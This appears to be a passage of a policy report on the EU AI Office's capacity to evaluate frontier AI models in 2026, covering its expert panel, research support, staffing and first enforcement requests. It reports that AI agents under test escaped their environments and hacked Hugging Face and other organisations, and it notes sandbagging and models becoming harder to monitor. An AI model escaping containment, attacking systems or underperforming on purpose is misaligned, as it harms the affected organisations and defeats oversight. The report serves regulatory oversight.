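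A provider cannot easily get an evaluator removed. The Commission may end an appointment if changed circumstances cast serious doubt on the expert's independence, or if the provider's objections "manifestly and unequivocally" prove that the expert does not meet the criteria. Few objections are likely to reach that standard, but a provider could repeat its complaint if it challenges a decision in court.

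These safeguards apply to appointed experts, but most of the contractors' work is writing tests, setting thresholds and briefing officials. The tender notice has no conflict-of-interest rules for that work, though such rules would normally be in the detailed tender specifications. Nobody outside the Commission can judge whether such conflicts exist for the lots on cyber offence and the agent interface, because the contractors' names are not known.

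## The scientific panel and the Joint Research Centre

Besides its staff and contractors, the AI Office can call on the scientific panel established by Article 68 of the AI Act and the Commission's Joint Research Centre (JRC). The panel can press the Office to investigate a particular model. The JRC has mostly worked on how to classify and measure models.

The panel started late. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025) set out its rules in March 2025. The European Commission took applications from 16 June to 14 September 2025 but appointed the members only on 1 June 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* (2026). The number of candidates may explain part of the delay. Metro.cz's *Dva univerzitní odborníci z Ostravy budou v panelu EU pro umělou inteligenci* reported that a Czech university with two members on the panel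 said more than 1,000 experts had applied.

The panel had held its first meeting by the time enforcement began in August, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). On 9 October it held a special meeting on loss-of-control incidents, whether people can still monitor what models do, and recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build more capable successors. Members first met in person at the second regular meeting, on 23 November, according to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*. The panel was set up too late to advise on the Code of Practice or the choice of contractors.

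### Sixty experts

The regulation caps the panel at 60 members, and the Commission filled every seat. Members serve for two years and can be reappointed. The European Commission's *Call for expression of interest for the establishment of a scientific panel* (2025) required candidates to have a doctorate or equivalent experience, a record of scientific impact, and expertise in at least one of eight areas, including model evaluation, cyber offence and the measurement of training compute. Expertise in measuring training compute could help the Office check a figure that it otherwise gets from the provider.

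At least four-fifths of the members must come from the EU or from Iceland, Liechtenstein or Norway. The European Commission lists 11 members from elsewhere, one short of the maximum, including two Americans, two Britons and two Canadians. The Office can therefore consult people its citizenship rule would prevent it from hiring. No country within the four-fifths group may have more than three members, and each should have at least one if it has a qualified applicant. All 27 EU member states got a seat. That is fair to them, but it probably left the panel with less testing experience, because people who have tested frontier models are concentrated in a few countries.

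During their two-year term, panel members may not work for a provider or have a contract with one that could affect their independence. This rule is stricter than the one for Article 92 experts, who are not automatically disqualified if they have a contract with a provider. There is no waiting period, so someone could apply shortly after leaving an AI company. Members must declare their jobs, consultancy and research funding from the past five years, as well as larger current investments, and the Commission publishes the declarations.

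As worded, the ban covers a member's own contracts but not their employer's. A researcher at an institute that tests models for OpenAI could apparently join, provided they declared this work. The narrow wording is probably deliberate, since a wider ban would have excluded much of the field, but it makes the published declarations more important than the ban.

Nothing comparable protects members' independence from the AI Office. Alessandro Abate, the Office's lead scientific adviser, was still on the list of members in November 2026. He would be in an awkward position if the panel had to vote on an alert about a risk that the Office had missed. His one vote in 60 would be unlikely to decide the matter, and he could easily abstain.

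The Commission pays members only for work on tasks that the Office has requested, either as rapporteur, who leads the task, or as contributor. A task normally has one rapporteur and two contributors. The other members get their travel costs back but no fee. Members who prepare an alert on their own initiative therefore appear to do it unpaid, although alerts are where the public most needs them to act without waiting for the Office.

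### From an alert to an evaluation

Under Article 90, the panel can send the AI Office a "qualified alert" if it has reason to suspect that a model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level or meets the conditions for systemic risk. The second ground can apply even if the model is below the 10^25 threshold and the Commission has not yet designated it.

A panel member who works on biosecurity might try a newly released model through an ordinary customer account and find that it can diagnose failed virus experiments better than most specialists. To alert the AI Office, the panel would have to set out the facts, the reasons for concern and the provider's contact details. At least half of all members, plus one, would have to support the alert, which means 31 votes on a full panel. The panel would then send it through a secure interface.

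The Office has two weeks from the day the alert is complete to decide whether to act. If it asks for more information, the alert is not complete until the answer arrives. The Office can then close the alert, request information from the provider, or open an evaluation under Article 92, after informing the AI Board. If it takes action, three panel members advise the Commission on the measures. The two-week limit applies only to the decision whether to act, and the tests could take months.

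An alert doesn't oblige the Office to test anything. An alert would be most useful when officials have missed a risk or are reluctant to confront a provider. A provider would also find it harder to argue in court that an evaluation was unjustified if 31 independent experts had asked the Office to look into the model.

The panel has limited access to evidence. It can ask the Commission to demand documents from a provider, but a rapporteur must make the request with the support of a third of the members and show that the task is impossible without the documents. The Office then decides whether the request is necessary and proportionate. Even if it agrees, only the rapporteur and the contributors may see what the provider sends. If an alert relied on such documents, at least 28 of the 31 members voting for it would have to trust colleagues who could not show them the evidence. An alert based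 on public information or members' own tests would be much easier to pass.

No alert from the panel is publicly known. The European Commission's page on the panel, last updated on 5 November 2026, mentions none, though it reports the special meeting on loss of control. This is fairly weak evidence that the panel has not sent one, because the Commission's rules require publication of the panel's opinions and recommendations, subject to exceptions for confidential information, but do not name alerts. The rules also require the Office to give reasons when it refuses a request for documents, but not when it closes an alert.

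Panel members may test models themselves if the Commission appoints them to carry out an Article 92 evaluation. The Commission must first check whether the appointment would compromise any work the member is already doing for the panel and, if so, give that work to someone else. The panel itself has no laboratory or testing staff, but it can advise on test methods. That makes it the obvious group to review the thresholds that contractors propose, as long as members who work with those contractors stay out of the review.

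### What the Joint Research Centre contributes

The JRC and the AI Office jointly run the panel's secretariat, whose work includes managing members' conflicts of interest. Before that, between September 2024 and June 2025, the JRC coordinated a worldwide pool of experts who worked out how to decide whether a model counts as general-purpose and when it might pose systemic risks. The Joint Research Centre (2025) published six of their studies in October 2025 and said the work had informed the Commission's guidelines on which providers have duties under the Act.

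Most of the six studies concern classification, covering training compute, the generality of a model, when a modified model becomes a new one, high-impact capabilities, and a model's reach. In the study on generality, Burden, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025) combine scores into a single measure and illustrate it with results from existing models, so the JRC's research does include measurements of real models. The Office can use a measure of generality to determine whether a model falls under the rules, but learns little from it about whether the model could help someone attack a hospital.

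In the study closest to the Office's testing work, which is about safety benchmarks, Fernandez Llorca, Eriksson and Gomez (2025) recommend reserving the most rigorous and costly safety evaluations for models that pass a set capability threshold or will be used in high-risk fields. This would suit a small office, but cheaper tests would have to determine which models pass the threshold, and those tests can miss a capability.

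The JRC also has people who examine AI systems in practice. Its European Centre for Algorithmic Transparency, with sites in Seville, Ispra and Brussels, supports enforcement of the Digital Services Act, according to a JRC vacancy notice. In March 2026, the JRC sought a researcher interested in benchmarking, red-teaming and user studies for its algorithmic transparency unit (Joint Research Centre, 2026). The ideal candidate would know general-purpose models, but the post focused on recommender systems and the protection of minors. These skills would transfer more easily to tests of manipulation than to tests of hacking or biology.

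The JRC's public accounts of this work do not give the number of staff or the computing power available for testing frontier models, or describe any dangerous-capability test of the JRC's own. The AI Office can probably rely on the JRC for help with statistics, classification and benchmark design. Little evidence suggests that the JRC could run a secure evaluation from a model's weights if the Office could not.

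### How much testing is enough

The best public evidence of what the two services can do together is the February 2026 *Science* paper *The science and practice of proportionality in AI risk evaluations* (Mougan, Morlock and colleagues, 2026). According to the Joint Research Centre, it grew out of a workshop that the AI Office held in April 2025. The paper is about how much evaluation a regulator can lawfully require of a provider. EU law requires a measure to be suitable for its aim, necessary, and not excessive in relation to its benefit, but nobody had worked out what this means for tests of AI models.

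For an evaluation to be suitable, it must provide enough information about the risk. The authors propose four criteria:

- It is realistic, reflecting the conditions in which someone would use the model.
- It is sensitive enough to detect meaningful changes in performance, so it is neither so easy that every model passes nor so hard that every model fails.
- It is specific to the risk, for instance by testing a step that an attacker would need to complete.
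- It is rigorous by the standards of measurement science.

An evaluation is necessary if no less burdensome evaluation would be at least as informative. The burden includes money, computing power, staff time and intrusiveness, such as access to sensitive parts of the model. The last step is to weigh the information against the burden. A more burdensome test is easier to justify for a riskier model or a larger provider. The paper also proposes considering how far a provider's constraints are "self-inflicted", which might cover a company that complains about lack of time after choosing an early release date.

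They apply this to a criminal who uses a model to find and exploit unknown flaws in open-source software. They compare three existing tests:

| Test | What it offers | Burden |
|---|---|---|
| HonestCyberEval | Points the model to code with flaws planted in it, so failure is more informative than success | Low |
| BountyBench | Closer to how security experts work, with a wider range of tasks | Higher, because it needs several connected systems |
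| CyberGym | Many varied flaws, high realism and stronger statistics | Apparently the highest |

Running CyberGym is not worth the expense if a model clearly fails HonestCyberEval, which shows the model where to look for a flaw. A model that can't exploit a flaw with that help is unlikely to find one in a large codebase. If the model passes, the result proves little, because real attackers get no such hints, and CyberGym may then be worth the extra expense.

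A hypothetical example shows when the additional tasks are useful. Suppose the Office worries about any model that can exploit more than 15% of flaws, and a model succeeds on 10% of them. With 40 tasks, the approximate 95% confidence interval runs from 1% to 19%, so the Office can't tell whether the model is above the threshold. With 1,000 tasks, the interval runs from 8% to 12%, which is entirely below it. If the Office worried only above 50%, 40 tasks would have been enough, and the provider would have paid for the other 960 unnecessarily.

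The stepwise approach is sensible, but it relies heavily on a simple screening test, which a capable model can fail through refusals, poor elicitation or sandbagging. Mougan and colleagues require a failure to be convincing and unambiguous before testing stops. This is the right standard, but an official may need a more intrusive test to know whether a failure meets it. The approach may also save less testing for the newest models, because a simple screening test seems very unlikely to clear models like those behind the Hugging Face attack.

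The paper gives no costs or scores for the three tests, and acknowledges that comparing them using the criteria still requires judgement. That judgement has some legal protection, because the EU's Court of Justice gives authorities discretion in complex technical assessments. The authors wrote in a personal capacity, so the Office would have to adopt the method formally before presenting it to a provider as its own policy.

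Nine of the 22 authors listed the AI Office as an affiliation, including Jan Brauner, Friederike Grosse-Holz and Luca Massarelli, and two came from the JRC. The rest included researchers from RAND and two from SaferAI, which is now a CBRN contractor. Max Hasin listed both the AI Office and METR, one of the contractors on loss of control. José Hernández-Orallo and Mario Fritz later joined the scientific panel. The Office's advisers, contractors and staff evidently come from overlapping groups of people, which helps them cooperate but makes independent criticism harder to find.

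The paper is good evidence that the Office employs people who can judge whether a test is worth running and recognise a weak one in a Model Report. It does not show that they had tested a frontier model, because it compares the three tests by design and reports no results from running them. The EU later tested Anthropic's Mythos model, but only months after US export control orders, according to The New Indian Express' *EU vows AI rules will protect Europeans. Will they?*.

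## Staffing on the eve of enforcement, April to July 2026

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that it said could beat most people at finding and exploiting security flaws in software. Anthropic shared the model with selected organisations, including Amazon, Apple and Nvidia, through Project Glasswing rather than releasing it to the public. The UK's AI Security Institute found that the model completed expert-level cybersecurity tasks more than 70% of the time, according to CEPS's *Why we have six months to regulate the AI* (2026). The AI Office had no such test results of its own. Piotr Müller, a Polish MEP, asked the Commission how many officials worked on advanced models and whether the EU had the technical capacity to enforce its rules on them.

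### What the AI Office knew about Mythos

The Office could not demand access to Anthropic's model before August, and the AI Act may not have covered the model at all. The law firm CMS wrote in *Mythos, Project Glasswing and regulating catastrophic risk caused by AI models* that Anthropic could probably have relied on the Act's exception for research and testing before release.

On 4 May Valdis Dombrovskis, the commissioner for the economy, said that Commission representatives had met Anthropic and received a technical briefing on the cyber capabilities and risks of its Mythos model, according to Reuters' *European Commission is in contact with Anthropic on Mythos, Dombrovskis says* (2026). Later that month Lucilla Sioli, the director of the AI Office, confirmed that the talks had not led to access, as IAPP's *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model* reported. She also said that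 "our analysis of the model" had found significant capabilities. Since the Office could not run the model, this analysis presumably relied on Anthropic's briefing and others' test results.

OpenAI was more forthcoming and shared its new cyber model with the AI Office in May, according to The Parliament Magazine's *Anthropic shuts the EU out of its most advanced cyber AI model*. Harry Law, a researcher at the University of Cambridge, told the magazine that Anthropic might want only the best outside testers, with little risk of leaks and little bureaucracy. He called the AI Office "an unknown quantity" and said the UK institute had a proven track record. If he is right, the Office's small staff limited its access to models as well as its working time, because companies share models voluntarily with testers they already trust.

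Commission officials travelled to San Francisco at the end of May to ask Anthropic for access to its Mythos model, according to Bloomberg's *EU Braces for Talks With Anthropic on Access to Mythos AI Model* (2026). Anthropic then offered access to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, rather than to the AI Office. ENISA could not yet use the model because the EU first had to set up secure arrangements for it, according to Digital Watch's *Anthropic offers ENISA access to advanced AI security model*.

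In June the US government restricted foreign access to Anthropic's Mythos and to Fable, a publicly released version with more safeguards. It had lifted the restrictions by 14 July, when MEPs questioned an Anthropic employee, according to IAPP's *MEPs question Anthropic's EU standing, discuss digital sovereignty*. On 10 September the Commission confirmed that ENISA was testing a later version, Mythos 5, alongside OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, according to The Next Web's *EU cybersecurity agency is now testing Mythos 5 and GPT-6 Astra*. Techzine's *EU cybersecurity agency gains access to Mythos 5 after a 3-month delay* reported that ENISA did not get the newest version, 5.1.

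The AI Office had therefore been briefed on Mythos by early May, but none of these accounts reports that it got access to the model itself. ENISA may share its findings, since it already supports DG CNECT on cybersecurity. But it is a separate agency and got access through an agreement with Anthropic rather than through the AI Act. Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier had said in May that the Commission would ensure access "if needed" once its powers began.

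### Counting the AI Safety unit

Henna Virkkunen, the technology commissioner, told Müller in a written answer that the AI Office had more than 140 staff, Agence Europe reported. She said over 40 of them worked in the AI Safety unit and that most of those had technical backgrounds, particularly in cybersecurity, which could mean as few as 21 people.

The late July counts are lower. They come from Stan's *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (2026), Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing* (2026), and two people who spoke to Soares.

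| Count | Where it comes from | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Over 40 | Virkkunen's reply to Müller | AI Safety unit |
| 38 | A Commission official, to Soares | AI Safety unit |
| 37 | Politico; also the result of subtracting 34 compliance staff from the 71 in Politis | AI Safety unit |
| 36 | Stan | The unit that evaluates models |
| About 35 | Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, to Soares | People who "work on enforcement" |

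The official who gave the figure of 38 also counted 34 people in the Regulation and Compliance unit and 145 in the whole Office. That makes 72 in the two enforcement units, one more than Politis reported. Such small differences probably mean little, since one person joining or leaving could explain them.

Touzet's figure needs more care. It can't cover both enforcement units, which had about 70 staff, but it could be a rounded count of either one. The Swedish business site Dagens PS, in Dagens PS's *EU blir världens AI-polis*, describes the 35 as the people who supervise the most powerful models, which points to the AI Safety unit. (The site credits the estimate to a "Théophile" Touzet, apparently the same person under the wrong first name.)

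Virkkunen's "over 40" is harder to reconcile with the other figures. She may have included seconded experts, trainees or recruits who had not yet started, or the unit may have shrunk in the meantime. The Commission has not explained the difference. Its public figures were also sometimes out of date. In May, its page on the AI Office still listed "more than 125" staff.

Most of the unit's staff were technical, so whether it had 35 people or 41, probably between 20 and 30 could help with an evaluation. Some of them also had to read Model Reports, manage contractors and talk to providers. According to IAPP, Politico reported in April that officials inside the Office considered it understaffed and thought it lacked the authority to respond to a major crisis.

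### The 38 additional people

On 31 July the Associated Press reported that the EU was expanding the AI Office with "an additional 38 people who will begin monitoring AI companies". Fortune ran the story under a headline about "a new team of 38 bureaucrats" (McNeil, 2026, *Brussels responds to explosion of AI risks with a new team*). A reader would have concluded that the new staff were about to start work.

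Soares had reported a day earlier that the Commission had only proposed the 38 posts, and that they depended on the EU budget for 2027. The existing AI Safety unit also has 38 staff by the official's count, so the two figures are easy to confuse.

Under a proposal from autumn 2025, the AI Office planned to add 53 staff to centralise enforcement and run a regulatory sandbox, where companies can try out AI systems under supervision, according to Bertuzzi (2025), in *EU’s AI Office seeks over 50 staff to support centralized operations*. The Commission intended to move 15 of them from other work in the Office and recruit the other 38.

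The plan was for new tasks, most of which concern AI systems rather than models. The Office now also supervises systems whose provider developed the underlying model, and systems built into very large online platforms and search engines, as the European Commission explained when enforcement began. For example, it has to check whether a company's chatbot tells users they are talking to a machine. Some of the 38 may turn out to be good at testing models, but the Commission did not request the posts mainly for that. Moving 15 existing staff could leave fewer people to work on models until the recruits arrive.

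### The call for 2027

By the end of July the Commission had also advertised for people to join the Office's "enforcement team". In the call, it estimates that it will have about 40 jobs for contract agents during 2027. These depend on the 2027 budget and on the EU's long-term budget for 2028 to 2034, and the Commission reserves the right to postpone or stop the recruitment. The long-term budget matters because a one-year contract that begins in mid-2027 runs into 2028.

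The 38 proposed posts and the 40 or so jobs in the call are probably largely the same. Both are for enforcing the AI Act and both depend on the 2027 budget, but the Commission has not said how they relate. Adding them together would probably count many jobs twice. It would take the two enforcement units from 71 people to 149, close to what critics have asked for, whereas the call alone would take them to about 111.

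Candidates could apply for one of four profiles until midday on 8 September:

| Profile | Main work | Experience required |
|---|---|---|
| Technology specialist | Build and run evaluations, investigate infringements, monitor new models | No minimum stated |
| Legal officer | Investigate infringements, develop procedures and guidelines | Two years with a master's degree in law, three with a bachelor's |
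| Operations specialist | Track contacts with providers, chase deadlines, help with procurement | No minimum stated |
| Paralegal | Research, case files, preliminary review of evidence | Two years |

The technology profile has ten specialisms. AI safety is the closest to testing and covers model evaluations, red-teaming, interpretability (the study of what happens inside a model) and ways around safeguards. The Commission also wants experts on particular risks, including the Code's four compulsory ones. Security specialists would work on protecting model weights, and infrastructure specialists would know the chips and systems that run models. The other six are machine learning, software engineering, sociotechnical research, technical project management, auditing, and forecasting.

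This list improves on the 2024 call, which asked for general technical experience in AI. The security and infrastructure specialists would be especially useful if the Office ever wants to run a model from its weights. But about 40 jobs are spread across ten specialisms and three other profiles. If half the jobs went to technology specialists, each specialism would get two people on average.

The Commission has not divided the jobs between the AI Safety unit and the Regulation and Compliance unit. It will place people according to their strengths and the Office's "evolving needs". This flexibility is sensible, since nobody knows how many formal cases there will be, but a few legal disputes could take up posts that would otherwise have gone to testing.

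The timing is a bigger problem. If recruitment is as slow as it was after the 2024 call, many of the new staff will not arrive in Brussels before June 2027, and they will still need to learn the job. The workload will grow soon after, when the grace period for older models ends in August 2027. The rigid pay scales and short contracts that slowed earlier hiring still apply.

### The request for 160 people

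In July, think tanks, MEPs and dozens of experts published an open letter about the new powers, according to Stan. They addressed it to Virkkunen and Commission President Ursula von der Leyen. The signatories include the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, according to the website of CERNAI, a University of Pavia research centre whose director also signed. SaferAI, which helps the Office with CBRN risks, was one of the organisations behind the letter.

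The letter's signatories mainly asked the Commission to make full use of its powers over models with systemic risk. *EU AI Act má 36 úředníků* (2026), published by AI Founders, a Czech website for entrepreneurs, reports that eight think tanks and dozens of experts asked the Commission to increase the team from 36 people to 160 by 2030. Neither CERNAI nor Soares mentions this request when describing the letter. Dagens PS separately reports that the work will probably take more than 150 people. It gives this number alongside Touzet's estimate of the current staff, so both figures may come from SaferAI.

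None of these accounts explains where the figures of 150 and 160 come from, or reports a reply from the Commission. It is also unclear whether the 160 would include the lawyers in the Regulation and Compliance unit, though the starting figure of 36 suggests that it would not. This 160 is separate from the roughly 160 staff that the whole AI Office had planned to have by the end of 2025.

Growing from 36 to 160 people by the end of 2030 would mean adding about 28 a year. The Office would have to recruit considerably more than that, because contract agents can stay for six years at most. The specialists who arrived in 2024 will have to leave in 2030, when the unit is supposed to reach full size.

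### A staffing sum for ten providers

A rough calculation can show what kind of supervision would need 160 people. The assumptions are that there are ten providers (the midpoint of the Future of Life Institute's estimate), that each releases two new models a year that need a full Model Report, and that an official has 40 working weeks a year for supervision after holidays, training and meetings.

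Reading a report properly might take one specialist three weeks for each of the Code's four compulsory risks, or 12 person-weeks per model. Testing the model might take two people four weeks for each risk, in line with the Code's guideline, for a total of 32 person-weeks. Updates, incidents and contact with a provider might take half of one person's time all year. The Office would also need perhaps 12 people to maintain its tests, infrastructure and contracts, and ten to work on two formal investigations at a time. Management and administration add 15%.

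The last column below assumes twice as many new models and twice as many people on each test.

| Work | Testing 5 of 20 new models | Testing all 20 | Testing 40, with larger teams |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading Model Reports | 6 | 6 | 12 |
| Updates, incidents and contact | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Testing new models | 4 | 16 | 64 |
| Tests, infrastructure and contracts | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| Formal investigations | 10 | 10 | 10 |
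| Management and administration | 6 | 7 | 15 |
| Total staff | 43 | 56 | 118 |

These workloads are guesses, and the result depends mostly on how many models the Office tests and how thoroughly. The first column suggests that a unit of 38 is only slightly too small to read every report and test a few models a year, assuming that nearly everyone is qualified for the work and that contractors develop most of the tests. If about 20 of the new contract agents joined the unit in 2027, it would have just enough people to test every new model once.

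The sum reaches 160 only with much heavier assumptions. Even in the last column, the total is only 118, or 152 with the 34 people in the Regulation and Compliance unit. The request therefore looks high for the AI Safety unit alone, but plausible for the two units together if companies release models faster and the Office wants to test them all in depth. It also leaves some room for uplift studies and emergencies, which the sum does not include.

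About 60 suitable people would be enough for the Office to check every provider's most important claims. AI Founders expects a team of 36 to act mainly on complaints, but thinks even half of the 160 would make systematic enforcement realistic.

### Which risks get the staff

With so few people, the Office has to decide which risks to leave for later. Laura Lazaro Cabrera of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil liberties group, warned the Commission against putting all its enforcement resources into cybersecurity and loss of control. According to Dagens PS, she argued that the Commission should not let headlines determine what it supervises. Mythos and the attack on Hugging Face had put those two risks in the news.

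Touzet also wants the Office to be selective, but she suggested starting with areas such as cyber. According to Soares, she added that biological risks and loss of control deserve attention even without a visible "warning shot". The two agree that publicity is a poor guide to priorities, but differ over how much of the Office's limited time should go to harms such as discrimination or threats to free speech.

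There is a good case for giving priority to the most severe risks. National data protection authorities, equality bodies and courts can deal with some discrimination and privacy cases, although they usually see the finished product rather than the model. Hardly any other EU body could test whether a frontier model helps people develop biological weapons, and the harm from a mistake in that testing could be much harder to reverse.

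But Lazaro Cabrera's warning fits the evidence on staffing. Virkkunen singled out cybersecurity when she described the unit's technical backgrounds, and cyber offence is the largest lot in the Office's tender. A team built this way will find cyber risks easiest to investigate, whatever its official priorities. To avoid neglecting other risks, the Office could keep at least two specialists on each compulsory risk and a few people on wider social harms, even during a cyber crisis. ENISA's access to Mythos 5 and GPT-6 Astra could help, because each cyber test that ENISA runs and shares would free the Office's staff to work on risks that no other EU agency is testing.

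## The first months of enforcement, August to December 2026

The AI Office's first big case began with an incident in July 2026, before the Office had the power to pursue cases. Two models that OpenAI was testing, including its flagship Sol, broke out of the test environment. They exploited an unknown flaw in third-party software to reach the internet and hacked Hugging Face's production systems, as Stan reported. More than 700 agents running on the two models joined the attack, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026).

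At the end of July, Anthropic disclosed that Claude had got into the systems of three organisations during cybersecurity tests. Irregular, a company that ran the tests with Anthropic, had misconfigured them, so Claude had a real internet connection in what should have been a simulation. Claude needed only simple techniques, such as exploiting weak passwords, according to KultureGeek's *L’Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic après les piratages*.

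Officials said in a briefing carried by Euronext that both companies had told the Commission about the incidents before making them public. The officials expected more information, though until 2 August they could only request it, not require it. They had not decided whether to "follow up more formally". Soares reported that the Digital SME Alliance, which represents small technology companies, complained that Europe had responded to the Hugging Face attack with "silence".

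### Two groups of requests

The Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. Mätzler, whose firm represents providers before the Office, gives this date in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, as does Wright (2026) in *AI Round-Up*. Borak (2026), in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*, reported on 26 August that more than 30 companies had already received requests, so the date of 29 August in a law firm's commentary on Mondaq is too late.

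The commentary on Mondaq divides the requests into two groups:

| | Safety and security | Training data and copyright |
|---|---|---|
| What the Office asked about | Protection of models, independent external evaluation, monitoring after release | Compliance with EU copyright rules, and a detailed summary of the training data |
| Who received the questions | Developers of some of the most advanced models; no full list is public | Companies that had neither published a summary nor joined informal talks with the Office |
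| How many | Not known | More than 30 |

News reports often merge the two groups. The Arabic news site Arab48 (2026), for example, wrote in October that the Commission was reviewing replies from more than 30 companies about their safety and security measures. If Mondaq's account is right, that number refers to the copyright group. It would be surprisingly high for the safety group, since the Future of Life Institute counts only 5 to 15 companies with systemic-risk models. Mätzler describes the arrangement a little differently, saying that providers of such models received extra questions on Article 55, but he too says that only some recipients had to answer them.

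The Commission did not name the recipients at first. In October Henna Virkkunen, the technology commissioner, confirmed that OpenAI and Anthropic were among them, along with several Chinese companies, according to dpa's *KI-Angriffe* (2026). She later told ECO that "the largest companies" had received the safety questions. It isn't clear which questions the Chinese companies got.

The copyright requests show how the Office treats cooperation, though they have little to do with testing. The Office spared companies that had already been talking to it informally.

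The safety questions are more useful. Virkkunen told ECO that the Office had asked how companies use outside experts to test their models. She called this an obligation under the AI Act, which slightly overstates the law. Article 55 requires providers to evaluate their models, but the duty to engage independent external evaluators comes from the Code of Practice and has two exceptions. The replies should show how often providers rely on those exceptions, and they may let the Office compare who tests each company's models and with what access. But they will describe tests that the providers arranged, so the Office will still have no results of its own.

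The Office has also opened channels for people to send it information without going through the providers. The Brussels Times' *EU's landmark AI Act imposes sweeping controls on tech giants* lists a complaints tool, a whistleblower tool and a channel for businesses that build on other companies' models. The whistleblower tool could matter most for testing, because an employee may know about an unfavourable test that the provider left out of its Model Report.

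### The force of a "simple request"

The Office titled its August letters "Simple request for information", which could suggest that a reply was optional. That would be correct for the providers of some AI systems under the Office's supervision. According to the commentary on Mondaq, the Office can question those providers either by simple request or by formal decision. They need not answer a simple request, but the Commission can fine them if they answer with incorrect or misleading information.

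The commentary makes no such distinction for general-purpose models. A request under Article 91 must state its legal basis, purpose, deadline and the possible fines, and the Commission can fine a provider under Article 101 for ignoring it. Virkkunen described the requests as binding, according to dpa. "Simple" probably means only that the Office sent the letters without a formal Commission decision.

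### The questions about escaped agents

Press accounts differ on when the Office asked about the summer's incidents. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported on 14 October that the EU was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over the incidents. According to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which relays the Euronews report, the Office sent requests because it was not satisfied with the documents the companies had volunteered. But the topics Virkkunen listed in Dublin that week were security, external evaluation and monitoring, the same as in August.

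The detailed questions seem to have come later. On 9 November, Virkkunen told four journalists in Lisbon that on Friday, 6 November, the Office had sent OpenAI and Anthropic specific questions about the incidents. Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* cites unnamed people who date this contact to October. Virkkunen was speaking three days after the date she gave, so she is probably right. Her date also fits KultureGeek's report that each company received two requests.

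The Office asked how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and how the companies had changed their risk assessment, security and safety practices in response. It also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming technically harder to monitor, according to a Rapporteur article summarised in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026). The answer matters to outside testers because, for instance, it is much harder to catch a model underperforming on purpose if its written reasoning no longer reveals what it is doing.

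Explaining the second round, Virkkunen told ECO that the companies had reported incidents as the Act requires, but that the Office still had no overall picture. She said the companies sometimes did not know what their own agents were doing, and that the Commission had learned of some incidents from the press.

Virkkunen's account suggests that a company's self-reporting may be incomplete even when the company isn't hiding bad news. If ten agents escape during a company's tests and its monitoring has an 80% chance of catching each one, the company will know about all ten only about 11% of the time. Fines will do little to prevent such incomplete answers, because the Commission can punish a wrong answer only if the company acted intentionally or negligently.

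The Office could count incidents more accurately by comparing the companies' lists with independent ones from victims, national cybersecurity authorities and the press. If a company reports 12 incidents, outsiders find 8, and 6 appear on both lists, then the company has caught 6 of the outsiders' 8, or three-quarters. If it caught the same share of all incidents, there were 12 / 0.75 = 16 in total. The two lists contain 14 different incidents, so about two are on neither list. The true total is probably higher, because both lists are likely to include the conspicuous incidents and miss the quiet ones.

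Such a count would also have to include other companies. In her 9 October address to the scientific panel, Virkkunen also mentioned incidents involving Google DeepMind, Meta and independent evaluators, according to Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*. OpenAI and Anthropic are the only known recipients of the November questions.

KultureGeek reports that both companies replied on 24 November, less than three weeks later. No other outlet gives that date, but a Commission spokesperson told Bloomberg in early December that the replies had arrived and officials were assessing them. Neither the Commission nor the companies have published these replies or the replies to the August requests.

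### Whether the Act covers a model under test

The companies may argue that the Act doesn't apply. It generally exempts research and testing before a model's release, and *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reported that lawyers dispute whether it covers these incidents.

A Commission official quoted by Punto Informatico said the Commission will not apply the rules during the testing phase, but that the Act applies if a model gets out of the test environment and affects the EU market, "as happened in the case of Hugging Face". Punto Informatico calls this a broad interpretation that could lead to the first court battles with the companies.

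Under the official's reading, a company that ran a careless test would break the law only if a model escaped and did damage in Europe. The Office would also have no right to look at the company's safeguards until they had failed.

Bloomberg's sources also describe an argument that the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. KultureGeek cites Article 55, which it says requires providers to assess and reduce the risks linked to developing their models. This seems the stronger basis, because it concerns what the company did before the test and does not depend on where the agents went. But it works best for a model already on the market. Stan describes Sol as OpenAI's flagship, which suggests that OpenAI was already selling it. If so, an exemption for unreleased models would be a weak defence for Sol, though a court could still decide otherwise.

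### No known evaluation by early December

On 4 December Bloomberg reported that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against OpenAI and Anthropic that month, although the decision could slip to January. The spokesperson said that the Commission had "only sent requests for information". Several headlines in October had already used the word "investigation", but a request for information is not a finding against anyone, as the certification firm Nemko noted about the August letters.

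| Step | Public record by 4 December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Requests for information | Sent on 24 August and 6 November |
| Procedural rules for evaluations | In force since 10 August |
| Article 92 evaluation | None known |
| Decision demanding access to a model | None known |
| Appointment of independent experts | None known |
| Formal proceedings | Planned for December or January, according to Bloomberg |
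| Fine | None |

If the spokesperson was right that the Commission had "only" sent OpenAI and Anthropic requests for information, it had not formally demanded access to either company's models. There is no such statement about other providers. The Commission must consult the AI Board before it starts an evaluation. Uuk's summary of the Board's meeting on 18 November mentions a review of technological developments, regulatory sandboxes and market surveillance, but no evaluation. However, officials could have consulted the Board in writing or kept a confidential item out of the summary.

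The public record also contains nothing about informal work. Officials can test a released model through an ordinary customer account without telling anyone, and a company can share a model voluntarily, as OpenAI did in May. So the lack of a known evaluation doesn't show that the Office has tested nothing or can't test. Four months is a short time to finish private tests, choose a model and draft a request for access that would withstand a legal challenge.

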